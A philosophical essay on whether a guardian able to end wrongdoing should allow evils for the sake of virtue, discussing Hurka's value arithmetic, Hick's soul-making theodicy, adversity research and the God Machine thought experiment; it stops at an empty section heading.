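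Mugging adds a further evil, because the mugger may enjoy his victim's pain. That enjoyment is vicious and might be worth −5. Hating it would be good, but by no more than 2.5. With the pain, the cruelty, a neighbour's compassion and the neighbour's hatred of the cruelty all included, the total is −10 − 5 + 5 + 2.5 = −7.5, which is worse than the same pain from a disease. (A full account would also credit the mugger with a little for his pleasure, since Hurka thinks that malicious pleasure is good as pleasure, but usually evil overall.)

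Another reason for preferring 0 does not depend on the arithmetic. On Hurka's account, being compassionate partly means wanting the pain to stop. This supports Mackie's remark that a God who let misery continue for the sake of sympathy would not be benevolent. Hurka also thinks that an ideally virtuous person cares about things in proportion to their value. If the pain is twice as bad as the compassion is good, such a person will care twice as much about ending the pain as about keeping the compassion.

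The comparative principle has some awkward consequences. Suppose a friend spends days choosing a present that gives you ten minutes of mild pleasure. Under the principle, all her kindness is worth less than those ten minutes, which seems wrong. One could limit the principle to attitudes towards evils, where it is more convincing. *Some Difficult Intuitions* raises the further doubt that an inappropriate attitude might be very intense and its object very minor. If a man is overcome with delight because his rival has stubbed a toe, his malice may well be worse than the injury. But an exception of this kind gives the guardian no reason to keep evils, because it means only that some vices are worse than the principle allows.

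### One sufferer and many sympathisers

The comparative principle compares each attitude with its object, but many people can feel compassion for the same person. If one victim's pain is worth −10 and each sympathiser's compassion is worth 5, two sympathisers bring the total to 0 and a third makes it +5. With a million sympathisers, the total is so high that the compassion seems to easily justify the pain.

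Even with a single sympathiser, the responses to a pain can outweigh it if other people respond to the compassion. Suppose that a second person admires the first person's compassion, a third admires the second's admiration, and so on, with each attitude worth half as much as its object. The values of the attitudes are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and their sum approaches 10, the disvalue of the pain, without reaching it. The responses fail to outweigh the pain only because the fraction is no more than a half. If each attitude could be worth 60 per cent of its object, the first three would be worth 6, 3.6 and 2.16, which already total more than 10. The comparative principle requires only that the fraction be less than one, so it does not by itself guarantee that an evil and everyone's responses to it will add up to something bad.

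Counting the sympathisers' own distress raises the number of sympathisers required but doesn't avoid this result. Hurka treats being pained by another's pain as part of compassion, and pain is bad. If each sympathiser's compassion is worth 5 and the distress in it −3, each adds only 2, so five bring the total to 0 and a sixth makes it positive. Giving extra weight to severe pain, a view Hurka also discusses, has the same effect as long as the extra weight is finite.

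We could solve this with a cap, so that all the responses to an evil, taken together, are worth less than the evil is bad. But the value of your compassion would then depend on how many other people had already responded. The millionth sympathiser might feel just what the first did, and act just as kindly, yet add almost nothing. *Some Difficult Intuitions* makes a similar complaint about theories on which later contributions to the value of the world count for less. On such theories, the earlier of two people identical down to the molecule would improve the world more than the later one.

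Fiction helps a good deal, but only within limits. On the earlier numbers, compassion is worth 5 when its object is real and 4 when it is imaginary. If ten people watch a play, their compassion is worth 40. If the same ten pity a real victim, the total is 50 − 10, which is also 40. The play is better for any smaller audience, but with eleven people the real case is better by 1.

So some evils might be defended this way if we add up value across people without a cap, but only in a narrow range of cases. The reasoning could justify harming a single, well-publicised victim whom the whole town pitied, but not the hundred thefts and assaults that only a few people ever hear about. It would also favour torturing that victim in the main square over doing it in a cellar. Most people would take this as evidence that some step in the addition is wrong, even if they could not say which. Anyone who thinks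 that there are things we may not do to one person for the sake of many also has a separate reason to reject the defence, whatever the total.

### Whether virtue outranks suffering

All these sums assume that virtue and pain can be measured on the same scale. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross denied that virtue and pleasure can be, writing in 1930 that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue". He thought virtue was infinitely better. Skelton (2024), in *Hierarchy and Heterarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, reads Ross as also holding that virtue is infinitely better than avoiding pain. If that view is right, even one neighbour's compassion outweighs the victim's pain, however bad the pain is.

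Hurka finds this hard to believe, because it would mean that a virtuous person in unremitting agony has an overwhelmingly good life with only a trace of evil in it, and would be worse off with slightly less virtue and no agony. Skelton gives the example of someone who needs medicine to prevent a serious illness and can get it only by telling a lie that will slightly damage his character. It seems reasonable for him to tell the lie.

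One of Ross's two arguments that virtue is infinitely better than pleasure was that people often feel a duty to become morally better but rarely, if ever, feel a duty to get pleasure for themselves. Skelton replies that even if we have no duty to pursue our own pleasure, it does not follow that virtue is infinitely better. The argument is weaker still when applied to pain, because it is much less plausible that people have no duty to prevent their own serious suffering. Moore held that pain is a far worse evil than pleasure is a good, so someone could agree with Ross about pleasure but disagree with him about pain.

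Ross's other argument was about cruelty. If virtue and pleasure were on one scale, a torturer's enjoyment could in principle be intense enough to outweigh his vice, which Ross thought could never happen. Skelton, following Hurka, answers that a little enjoyment of someone's minor misfortune may be good overall, as when we laugh at a friend's small failure. For torture, he suggests that each extra unit of pleasure might add less value than the one before, with the total never exceeding a fairly low limit. The torturer's pleasure could then never make up for his cruelty and his victim's pain, even if virtue were not infinitely valuable.

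Even if Ross was right, his ranking would do little to justify the evils that the guardian controls, such as mugging, though it makes a better case for pains such as toothache. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Hastings Rashdall held that virtue is the greatest good and vice the greatest evil. A mugger's cruelty would then be on the same high level as the neighbour's compassion, which is where Mackie's regress begins.

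Aristotelians object to Hurka on other grounds. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good*, a reply to him, defends the view that virtue contributes to a person's welfare without being reducible to it. It also defends the view that virtue's value differs in kind from the goodness that consequentialists find in states of affairs, and is in some sense greater. This may well be a better account of why people should care about being virtuous. But the argument for keeping evils works only if we can weigh virtue against the victim's pain and find the town better overall. If virtue has a different kind of value, we cannot simply add it to that sum, and calling its value greater does not show that anyone should suffer so that someone else can be virtuous.

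### Creating, preserving and failing to remove an evil

Aristotle counted courage in battle as a virtue, but he does not support preserving evils so that people can be brave. In the tenth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that nobody chooses war for its own sake, and that only a thoroughly murderous person would turn his friends into enemies in order to have battles. Brave people fight in order to have peace, so someone who starts a war to make bravery possible has misunderstood its purpose.

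His example is about creating an evil, but the guardian could also take the less drastic step of prolonging an evil, or letting it continue, for the sake of virtue. Suppose two families in the town bear a long feud with great patience. The guardian might have started the feud to give them something to be patient about. Or it might burn a letter of apology from one family that would have ended the feud. Or it might be able to end the feud with a word, but say nothing because it admires how well they are coping.

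The outcomes of these cases are equally good. If the feud is worth −10 and the patience +5, the total in each case is −5, when the guardian could have had 0. The cases differ in what the guardian does to the families. Ross, like many others, held that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them, so he could say that the guardian wrongs the families more by starting the feud or burning the letter than by keeping quiet. Its silence would then be less bad, but the families' patience would still not excuse it.

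A guardian that fails to end the feud may have another excuse. It may be busy fighting a fire, or the families may have asked it to stay out of their affairs. Those reasons would be just as good if the families bore the feud badly.

Moore did think it can be right to create one evil in response to another, as in punishment. But there is reason to punish only after a wrong has happened. In the earlier example, punishment raised the total from −10 to −5, but a guardian that arranged a crime in order to punish the criminal would have lowered the total from 0 to −5.

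The value of compassion can still affect what the guardian does when it cannot prevent every evil. Suppose two bullies are causing their victims equal pain, and the guardian has time to stop only one bully. The first victim has a neighbour who sits up with her every night, but nobody knows about the second. If the guardian helps the first victim, an unpitied pain of −10 remains. If it helps the second, the remaining pain and the neighbour's compassion add up to −5. Other things being equal, the guardian should therefore help the second victim.

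## Whether people need evil to struggle against

Hurka's comparative principle weighs an attitude against the evil it responds to, but leaves out how the experience may affect the person afterwards. Suppose a man nurses his neighbour for a month after a stabbing and is kinder to everyone for the next forty years. His compassion during that month may be worth less than the stabbing was bad, but the forty years of kindness might be worth more. The guardian therefore has to consider whether struggling against evil makes people good. It also has to consider whether people find life worth living only while they have something to struggle against.

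### Hick's soul-making argument

John Hick, a British philosopher of religion, gave the best-known version of the claim about character to explain why a loving God would make a world as dangerous as ours. In *Philosophy of Religion*, Hick (1963) complained that sceptics imagine God as a man building a cage for a pet, who would make it as comfortable as possible. He later compared people to children instead. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)* quotes, he says that children need surroundings that bring out the best in them, and that their immediate pleasure matters less.

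We can set out his argument in four premises:

1. The purpose of human life is for free people to develop good character, and this matters more than pleasure.
2. Character that people build up by their own choices and efforts is worth more than character that someone gives them ready-made.
3. People can build up character only in a world with dependable natural laws, real dangers and a real chance of loss.
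4. The good that results is great enough to justify the evils people meet on the way to it.

Hick supports the third premise by imagining a world in which nobody can come to harm. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a robbed bank fills up with money again, and a climber who falls floats to the ground. Nobody needs to work, because idleness has no bad effects. Science is impossible because gravity operates only when it won't hurt anyone. Hick argues that courage would have no point in such a world and that people could not even form the idea of kindness. He concludes that this world, however pleasant, would be "the worst of all possible worlds" for developing character.

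Even with no wrongdoing, the guardian's town would be nothing like this paradise, because people would still face disease, accidents and hail. Hick's wording is compatible with such a town. He says that if our world lacked its actual trials it would need others in their place, but he excludes humanity's "own very considerable contribution" from those trials. He explains wickedness separately, arguing that God could not create free persons and also guarantee that they would never do wrong. His claim about hardship therefore gives the guardian much less reason to leave crime in the world than to leave disease and danger.

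Earp (2024), in *God and the Problem of Evil*, objects that Hick considers too few possible worlds. He imagines a parent planning a play space for two children. The parent could pad everything and serve ice cream all day in front of the television. The parent could instead provide ordinary toys, including a bat that one child might use to hit the other, or could occasionally poison the children's food. Earp agrees with Hick that the padded room would be bad for the children, but says this does not justify the poison. He asks why free choice, perhaps with a few natural risks, would not provide enough trouble to build character.

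Earp proposes keeping the blow from the bat and getting rid of the cancer. The guardian could propose the reverse, since its town would still have cancer but not the blow. Even if people need some trouble, it doesn't follow that they need both kinds, or as much of either as they have now.

### People whom hardship does not improve

Hick admitted that although hardship makes some people patient and unselfish, it often produces resentment, fear and "disintegration of character" instead. One of his two replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies*, is that the world offers opportunities for growth without guaranteeing it, so if people respond to suffering by becoming bitter, the fault is theirs and not God's. This is hard to accept in the worst cases, because some traumas leave a person psychologically unable to respond well, and it seems cruel to tell her that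 she missed an opportunity.

His other reply was that soul-making continues after death. In *Evil and the Infinite Future Good*, Hick (1966) held that every person will eventually share in an endless good and see it as justifying what they went through. He distinguished this from compensation, which would give more happiness to those who had suffered more. Hick's infinite good is the same for everyone and outweighs any finite amount of suffering.

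The guardian cannot use this reply, because it has no afterlife to offer. If a mugging leaves a woman afraid to go out for the rest of her life, the guardian has to count that as a loss. The reply also sets no limit on how many muggings to allow, since an infinite good outweighs four thousand as easily as forty. And it excuses the muggings only if nobody could reach the good without them, so Hick needs his second premise, that character people acquire by struggling is worth more than character they are born with. He called this a value judgement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is in tension with the belief that God is perfectly good without ever having had to acquire a virtue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hick later stopped using soul-making to explain the design of a loving personal God, although he kept the idea that people continue to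 develop after death.

Some suffering gives the sufferer no chance to learn from it, as when a baby dies of a disease or an adult dies suddenly of a stroke. Earp adds that evil is spread very unevenly. Some people have one disaster after another until they despair, while others have hardly any trouble, which would be strange if evil were meant to teach people. Hick rejected the reply that the human species improves over the centuries even if many individuals do not. He thought each person develops morally on their own, and that people today probably live on much the same moral level as people four thousand years ago.

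EBSCO's *Evil and the God of Love by John Hick* explains that Hick thought suffering that looks excessive or pointless creates an air of mystery that helps soul-making. The summary's objection is that he would still have to show that the mystery justifies the suffering. The mystery would be even harder to create in the town, where everyone knows that the guardian could have stopped the crime.

Even when suffering teaches someone, the person who learns may not be the one who suffers. Richard Swinburne, another philosopher of religion, accepts this and suggests that victims of the transatlantic slave trade had the good of "being of use", because their suffering gave other people the chance to respond well. Laura Ekstrom replies that this ignores the dignity of the victims, who never agreed to be useful in this way. Eleonore Stump and others defend a victim-centred constraint, under which God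 may allow a person to suffer only if the suffering benefits that person. D. Z. Phillips went further. *Religious responses*, a teaching resource from the Welsh exam board WJEC, reports his view that a child's death from cancer is bad enough in itself and would be far worse if someone had planned it for a purpose.

Phillips's point applies to the guardian. If the guardian lets a mugging happen so that a passer-by can practise being brave, it is using the victim as a means to improve someone else. If it instead accepts the victim-centred constraint, it may allow only those wrongs that will improve the people who suffer them. It would then have to know in advance which victims a mugging would strengthen, and stop every other mugging in the town.

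### What psychologists have found about adversity

How often adversity leaves people better off is partly an empirical question. The best-known evidence that it can help comes from *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010), by the psychologists Mark Seery, Alison Holman and Roxane Cohen Silver, who followed a national sample of 2,398 Americans over several years. Participants reported whether, and how often, they had experienced each of 37 kinds of bad event, including serious illness, bereavement, natural disaster and physical assault. People who had been through some adversity were better off on average than both those who had been through a great deal and those who reported none. They had less distress, fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress and higher life satisfaction, and recent misfortunes affected them least.

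The design can't establish that adversity caused the difference. People who report no misfortunes are unusual, and they might have fewer close relationships and so fewer people to lose. Seery and his colleagues also relied on a quadratic equation to find the U shape, and Uri Simonsohn argued in 2018 that this method can indicate a U where the true relationship only levels off. Still, a study by Seery and colleagues (2013) found a similar pattern in the laboratory, where people with a moderate history of adversity coped better with a painful task and a stressful test than people with either none or a lot.

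Many people say that a trauma changed them for the better, a change psychologists call post-traumatic growth. Checking such reports requires measuring people before the trauma as well as after it. Patricia Frazier and colleagues did this in *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?* (2009), testing undergraduates twice, about two months apart. Between the tests, 122 of the students went through a traumatic event. The growth these students reported on a standard questionnaire was mostly unrelated to the measured change in their relationships, sense of meaning and similar matters. Students who believed they had grown more tended to have become more distressed, while those whose scores had improved tended to have become less distressed.

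Two months is a short time to grow in, and a student's bad term is much less severe than a war. But the result is a serious problem for the many studies that simply ask people whether they have grown. It also matters to the guardian, because many people in a town could sincerely say that the crime wave had made them stronger when it had not.

*Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann 2019) is a meta-analysis of 122 longitudinal studies of good and bad life events, with about 98,000 participants in total. Self-esteem, relationships and people's sense of mastery tended to improve after both kinds of event. There was no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect, and no genuine growth in meaning or spirituality was found after either. Most of the studies with a control group found no significant difference between people who had been through the event and people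 who had not, so some of the improvement may have happened anyway.

Together, these studies make it plausible that moderate adversity can help some people cope, but unlikely that suffering is the only way to grow. They are weaker evidence about Hick's claim than they appear, because he was talking about virtue, and a person can have high self-esteem and few symptoms of stress without being generous or brave. The studies also leave out everyone the adversity killed, which is a large omission if the guardian is deciding what to do about murder.

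These findings are even weaker evidence on whether people need wickedness. Seery's study counts both assaults and earthquakes toward a person's total adversity, and someone who was never assaulted could easily reach the moderate total that seems to help through a few illnesses and bereavements. To show that wrongdoing has a special benefit, researchers would have to compare people who suffered from it with people who suffered equally from something else. The nearest large comparison, *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys* (Kessler et al., 2017), examined damage rather than growth. It used surveys of 68,894 people in 24 countries and found that traumas involving violence between people carried the highest risk of post-traumatic stress disorder.

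Some evidence supports the other side. Michal Bauer, Christopher Blattman, Julie Chytilová and colleagues (2016), in *Can War Foster Cooperation?*, reviewed nearly twenty studies and found that people exposed to wartime violence tended to cooperate more with others in their communities and to join more local groups. This is a moral benefit, and it follows one of the worst things people do. But the studies mostly compared these people with others who saw less of the war, so they can't show whether an equally severe flood would have had the same effect. The extra cooperation also seemed to go mainly to people's own group, which could make the next war more likely.

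### Whether life would be worth living without a struggle

Even if the townspeople would be just as virtuous without any wrongdoing, they might be bored. The philosopher and reformer John Stuart Mill once had a fear of this kind. His father had educated him from early childhood to improve the world, and he expected that work to make him happy. In his *Autobiography* (1873), Mill describes asking himself in 1826, at age twenty, whether he would be happy if all the reforms he hoped for came about instantly. He realized he would not, and he fell into a depression that lasted for months.

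Mill was troubled partly by the thought that if reformers succeeded in making everyone free and comfortable, pleasures might stop being pleasures without struggle and privation to keep them up. He came to reject the conclusion, which people sometimes draw from his story, that human beings need problems to solve. Two years later he read Wordsworth's poems, and he seemed to learn from their delight in nature and ordinary feeling where happiness would come from "when all the greater evils of life shall have been removed". He believed that this joy had no connection with struggle, and that every improvement in people's lives would make it richer.

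Mill's recovery doesn't prove that everyone could manage without a struggle. But his original question was only about himself. Even if abolishing every injustice had left him miserable, it would have been a great relief to the many more people who were suffering from injustice.

The American philosopher and psychologist William James had a milder version of the same experience at Chautauqua, a summer resort in New York State devoted to education and self-improvement. His 1899 essay *What Makes a Life Significant?* describes a happy week there. The town held many thousands of people and was beautifully laid out in a forest, with a college and everything else its visitors could need. It had no poverty, drunkenness or crime. Yet when James left, he was surprised to feel relieved and to wish for something savage, even something as bad as a massacre, to restore the balance. He had missed danger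 and effort. He thought people want to see the fight between good and evil still going on, and at Chautauqua good had already won.

On the train home from Chautauqua, James saw a workman high up on an iron building and realised that he had been looking for heroism in battles and old stories when it was all around him in ordinary labour. He eventually concluded that a life has significance when someone pursues an ideal with courage and endurance, and that people will always have the chance to do this, wherever they live. On that view, the trouble with Chautauqua was that its visitors had nothing hard to do, and work such as building a bridge could have fixed that without introducing crime.

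### Four things a struggle may need

People who say that life needs a struggle may mean that it needs difficulty, real stakes, an opponent, or a wicked opponent. If the guardian eliminates wrongdoing, only the wicked opponent has to disappear.

Difficulty would remain in the town, and even in a world with no evil, since it would still be hard to play the violin well or prove a theorem. Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that difficulty is a large part of what makes achievements valuable. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that competently produces some result, and a thing is difficult if it takes enough intense effort. The effort is valuable because people exercise their will and reason in making it, and it does not have to be against anything bad. A climber who spends years preparing for a mountain uses these capacities as fully as a detective who spends years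 pursuing a gang.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), Bernard Suits describes a world where people still face difficulty but have no practical need to. He defines playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole and drop it in, but accepts a rule against this because the rule makes golf possible. Suits then imagines a Utopia in which machines instantly provide whatever people want and nobody has psychological troubles. Since nothing is wrong, nobody needs to do good deeds. He argues that the only thing left worth doing is to play games. If a man in Utopia misses carpentry, he can build a house by hand, but he has chosen to ignore an easier way of getting one, so his carpentry has become a game.

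Many readers find this depressing, as Suits expected. At the end of the book, his hero the Grasshopper has a vision of the people of Utopia deciding that life isn't worth living if they are only playing games. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that problems solved long ago need solving again, and eventually they turn against the machines. The vision suggests that, for some people, difficulty isn't enough unless they also believe their work matters.

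This is the demand for real stakes, meaning that something good or bad depends on whether one succeeds. The guardian's town has plenty of them, since patients die if the doctors give up on a disease. Curing a disease also seems finer than winning at golf, but much of the difference is that the patients recover, so it is no reason to keep the disease going.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what would happen if even these stakes disappeared. In its "solved world", advanced AI and other technologies can do every practical task better than people can. Other kinds of effort could become unnecessary along with paid work. People exercise partly to be fit and study partly to know things, but a drug might make them fit and a machine might put the knowledge directly into their brains. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. He thinks pleasure, rich experience and activities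 people enjoy for their own sake could all survive it. Purpose is harder to preserve, because it seems to require that one's effort make a difference.

Bostrom's partial answer is that people can have artificial purposes. They can adopt goals that require their own effort, so that no machine could achieve them on their behalf. They can also give purposes to one another. If your friend wants you to write her a song yourself, only you can satisfy her wish, so it matters whether you do. It is hard to say whether such purposes would be enough for a whole life, since nobody has lived in a solved world. But in Bostrom's world, machines that can do everything threaten purpose, and they would still threaten it if some evil remained for them to deal with. People would gain little purpose from a burglary if the guardian would always catch the burglar before they could.

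A struggle may also need an opponent, but the opponent need not be a bad person. Chess and tennis players try hard to beat each other and often remain friends. Well-meaning people can disagree strongly about how to spend a town's money, and a woman who speaks against a mistaken majority needs courage even if nobody in the majority is wicked. James looked for an opponent that was not a person at all. In his 1910 essay "The Moral Equivalent of War", reprinted in *Memories and Studies* (1911), he took seriously the militarists' claim that war teaches courage, discipline and the surrender of private interests. He was a pacifist, but he thought pacifists would never win the argument until they offered something else that could teach the same virtues.

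William James proposed conscripting all young men for several years into an army against nature. They would work in coal mines, fishing fleets, foundries and on the frames of skyscrapers, and come back tougher and more aware of the hard work that other people's comfort depends on. Compulsory labor might not make people public-spirited, and nobody tried the scheme on the scale he wanted. But his proposal shows that someone can think struggle is indispensable and still want to abolish war.

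James also thought that hardly any Americans, North or South, would vote to erase the Civil War from history and replace it with a peaceful settlement, because they treasured the memory of its sacrifices. But he thought none of them would agree to start another such war in cold blood for the same gains. People who look back on a struggle are attached to what they became in it and to each other, but that attachment doesn't give the guardian a reason to arrange another struggle.

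A wicked opponent is the one thing the town would certainly lose. Without wrongdoing, nobody could stand up to a bully, free a slave or forgive a betrayal. These are among the most admirable things people do, and playing games or coping with hailstorms cannot fully replace them. But each of them, like compassion, aims to end or repair something bad, so a person who frees slaves would not mind if someone else had already freed them all.

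The ability to resist wrongdoing might be worth keeping. People who had never met a liar could be easily deceived if lying ever came back, so a town whose guardian might fail has a reason to stay in practice. It could do much of this through history, plays and drills, just as people learn to escape from fires without a real fire. Whether that would be enough is uncertain, since it is easier to rehearse courage than to have it. But the purpose of this practice is to prepare for the return of wrongdoing, so the townspeople would need it less the more reliably the guardian could keep wrongdoing at zero.

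## Whether people should be left free to do wrong

A guardian that makes wrongdoing impossible takes away the freedom to choose wrongly from everyone in the town, including people who would never have hurt anybody. Many religious thinkers have held that this freedom is worth the wrongs that follow from it. Philosophers call this argument the free-will defence, because believers mostly use it to defend the goodness of God against arguments like Mackie's.

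Plantinga gave the best-known modern version of the free will defense in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974). He held that a world of people who are free to choose between right and wrong, and who do more good than evil, is worth more, other things being equal, than a world with no free people. Even an omnipotent God cannot make someone freely do right, because a person who is made to do right isn't doing it freely. God therefore had to accept the risk of wrongdoing to create free people.

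Mackie objected that if people can freely choose well on one occasion, it is logically possible for them to always do so, so God could have created only people who would. Plantinga answered that God does not control what free people would choose, and that perhaps everyone God could have created would have gone wrong at least once. The guardian can ignore this dispute, since it did not create the townspeople and some of them do go wrong. Mackie also asked why God does not leave people free to choose rightly and step in only when they begin to choose wrongly. This question is more relevant to the guardian. Mackie thought a believer could answer only that the value of the freedom in a wrong choice outweighs its wrongness, and he pointed out that believers do not talk about sin that way in other contexts.

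It is hard to believe that the value of acting freely outweighs the harm of any particular crime. If a man beats his wife, the fact that he chose to do it doesn't make up for what he did to her. It is more plausible that the general power to choose is valuable, even though each misuse of it is simply bad. A well-intentioned agent then needs to know whether it can prevent the worst misuses without destroying that power.

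### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined a supercomputer that does roughly what Mackie asked about. The same two philosophers restate the idea in a later paper, Persson and Savulescu (2016), *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. The machine works like this:

1. It monitors the mental states of every human being.
2. It registers when someone is about to decide on a grossly immoral act, such as murder, torture or rape, or has just decided on one.
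3. Within nanoseconds, it makes that person change his mind or forget the whole thing, and he doesn't notice.

It leaves all other decisions alone, including decisions to commit smaller wrongs such as petty theft. Its inventors limit it this way because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it.

In the guardian's town, the machine would eliminate nearly all evil in the narrow sense and only reduce wrongdoing in general. It might miss some of the careless harms that Card counts as evils, since a factory owner who never thinks about his boiler makes no decision for the machine to cancel. Persson and Savulescu mention that we could also imagine the machine preventing unintentional acts.

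The machine would not make anyone a better person. Savulescu and Persson advocate moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical methods to strengthen motives such as sympathy. They do not count the God Machine as an example, because it strengthens nobody's motives and only takes away the ability to do certain things. They discuss the machine to find out whether most people's horror at the idea has a rational basis, and they do not expect anyone to build it.

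Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, doubts that the machine is intelligible, given established views about how beliefs, desires and intentions lead to action. Suppose a man hates his brother, wants him dead and has a loaded gun. If the machine deletes only his decision to shoot, he still has the hatred, the gun and the opportunity, so he will presumably again decide to shoot a moment later. To stop him for good, the machine would have to remove the hatred as well, which is a much bigger change to his mind than cancelling one decision. And if he knows about the machine, it is unclear whether he can intend to shoot at all, since people don't normally intend what they know to be impossible.

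The timing matters too. If the machine waits until the last moment, the brother may see the gun and learn that someone in his family wants to kill him. Young notes that this would change their relationship, so it may be better to step in earlier. But the earlier the machine steps in, the more of the man's thinking it has to control.

These problems may well be serious for a device that edits minds, but they don't apply to a guardian that jams the gun. The guardian saves the brother's life without changing the man's hatred or his decision.

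### Harris and the freedom to fall

The philosopher John Harris has been the machine's most persistent critic, and he made his main argument before the machine appeared in print. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris 2010) starts from a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks freedom consists in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. Without the freedom to fall, he argues, people would no longer choose the good, and "there is no virtue in doing what you must."

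Harris recommends making people better through education, wide reading and bringing children up to consider others, and he doesn't object to laws. These give people reasons not to do wrong, whereas some forms of moral enhancement might make doing wrong impossible.

The argument has less force against the God Machine, which prevents only atrocities, than against a guardian that stops every lie. A shopkeeper could still short-change a blind customer, so her honesty would still be a virtue. The townspeople would lose only the virtue of not committing atrocities, for which most people already deserve little credit.

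Harris also complained, in his book *How to Be Good* (2016), that the machine would prevent anyone from learning from moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. They add that some acts are too terrible to be justified by what people learn from them, and refer to Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. Ivan Karamazov describes two parents who torture their small daughter, and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil if that knowledge requires such suffering. People also don't seem to need to commit such acts to learn that they are wrong, since nearly everyone who knows that torturing children is wrong learned it without torturing a child.

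### A mechanism that never has to act

Savulescu and Persson's main defence of the machine relies on an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1969 attacked the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In their version of his argument, you weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, a mechanism in your brain would have forced you to make the same decision if you had been about to decide wrongly. You couldn't have decided wrongly, but the mechanism never did anything. You seem to deserve as much praise as someone with an ordinary brain, because you decided for exactly the same reasons.

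If so, the God Machine would leave most people's responsibility unchanged. Someone who never comes close to murder is like the person with the idle mechanism. Only the would-be murderer, whose mind the machine changes, would get no credit for what he then does.

Harris replied that this is like being in a room you don't know is locked, which you are not free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree that you aren't free to leave, but say that if you want to stay, you stay freely. They imagine that you could get up and check the door but don't bother because you want to stay. They think it would be odd if whether you stay freely depended on a lock you never chose to test.

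Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers with cases in which someone loses an ability without finding out. A government secretly cancels your passport, but you never try to travel. The God Machine comes to dislike Italian and erases your knowledge of it while you sleep, and you die before you would next have spoken it. Many seriously ill people hoard painkillers in case they want to end their lives, and the machine might secretly replace the pills with sugar. Harris thinks the person in each case has lost something, even if they never try to use it.

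He seems right about that, and the two sides are partly discussing different things. John Locke, whose locked room is the model for these examples, held that the man inside stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Persson and Savulescu are discussing whether people act freely and responsibly, which a person can still do after losing an option, while Harris's cases are about which options people have.

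But Harris chose abilities that are worth having. Losing them matters because travelling, speaking Italian and, arguably, ending one's own suffering are good or permissible. To show that it is bad to lose the ability to torture someone, he would need an example of an ability that is useful only for doing something terrible. A man who discovered that he had been unable to torture anyone for the past ten years might feel insulted, but it is hard to name anything worthwhile that he had missed.

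The defence faces a further difficulty because everyone in the God Machine's society knows about the machine. Frankfurt's mechanism, by contrast, is secret, and Persson and Savulescu say that the lock doesn't affect your deliberation because you are not conscious of it. Young points out that people ordinarily deserve praise for not doing something grossly immoral partly because they know they could have done it. Under the machine, a man who spares his enemy knows that he had no alternative, and neither he nor anyone else can be sure that he would have done so without the machine.

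That is a real but narrow loss, because it affects people who are seriously tempted to commit an atrocity and would have resisted. The guardian could restore their chance to resist only by letting those who would not have resisted commit theirs.

In Savulescu and Persson's story, a character called the Freedom Lover wants to escape this situation. He enrols on a course of moral enhancement so that he never wants to do anything the machine would stop. Young says it is debatable whether this could make him completely free, because he still could not commit a grave wrong.

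### Laws, lists and who reviews them

Harris compared accepting the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Savulescu and Persson think it is more like accepting the law. In a passage quoted in the review *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, they point out that people are already not free to commit serious crimes, since the law forbids them on pain of punishment. The machine only makes these crimes impossible as well, and they say the absence of victims outweighs any loss.

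They admit that the machine goes further than the law, since people can break laws. This difference seems more important than they allow, because some laws are wicked. In the nineteenth century, many Americans broke the law by hiding people who had escaped from slavery. If a machine had enforced that law, nobody could have hidden anyone. Being able to do what the authorities consider a grave wrong is therefore sometimes valuable even to good people, and it is more valuable the more likely the authorities are to be mistaken.

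In a related objection, Harris asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review it regularly. If people began committing a borderline kind of act often, the assembly would have a stronger case for adding it to the machine's list of forbidden acts. But a few acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people who have not consented, would always be forbidden, and others would always be permitted. The machine would stop members of the assembly from changing the status of any of these.

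So the machine would sometimes change the minds of legislators as well as murderers. Persson and Savulescu reply that democracy is fallible, and that Germany democratically elected Hitler in 1933. President Hindenburg actually appointed him chancellor, after his party had won the most seats in parliament but not a majority. No one could correct a mistake on the machine's permanent lists, though an entry such as a ban on torture may look harmless. Many constitutions also try to protect certain rights from being voted away, but people can amend or replace a constitution that turns out to contain a mistake.

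Even with a correct list, the machine would have to decide whether a shooting was murder or self-defence, and whether a dying patient had really consented to a fatal dose. Harris argues that a machine able to make such distinctions would have to think for itself, so nobody could rely on it to follow its inventors' programme. He imagines it concluding that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and making sure that all future children are born without either. His example is far-fetched, but a much smaller mistake about what counts as self-defence could leave many people helpless against their attackers.

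Persson and Savulescu find it strange that billions of people are comfortable with the idea of a God who knows all their thoughts but not with the machine. But believers think God is perfectly good, while a machine might malfunction. Persson and Savulescu reply that a God who allows people to torture children may not be reliable either. This is a fair challenge to believers, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to trust the machine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Better living through chemistry*, also argues that people may be unfree merely because the machine has power over them, even if it never uses that power.

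### Why the ability to do wrong might matter

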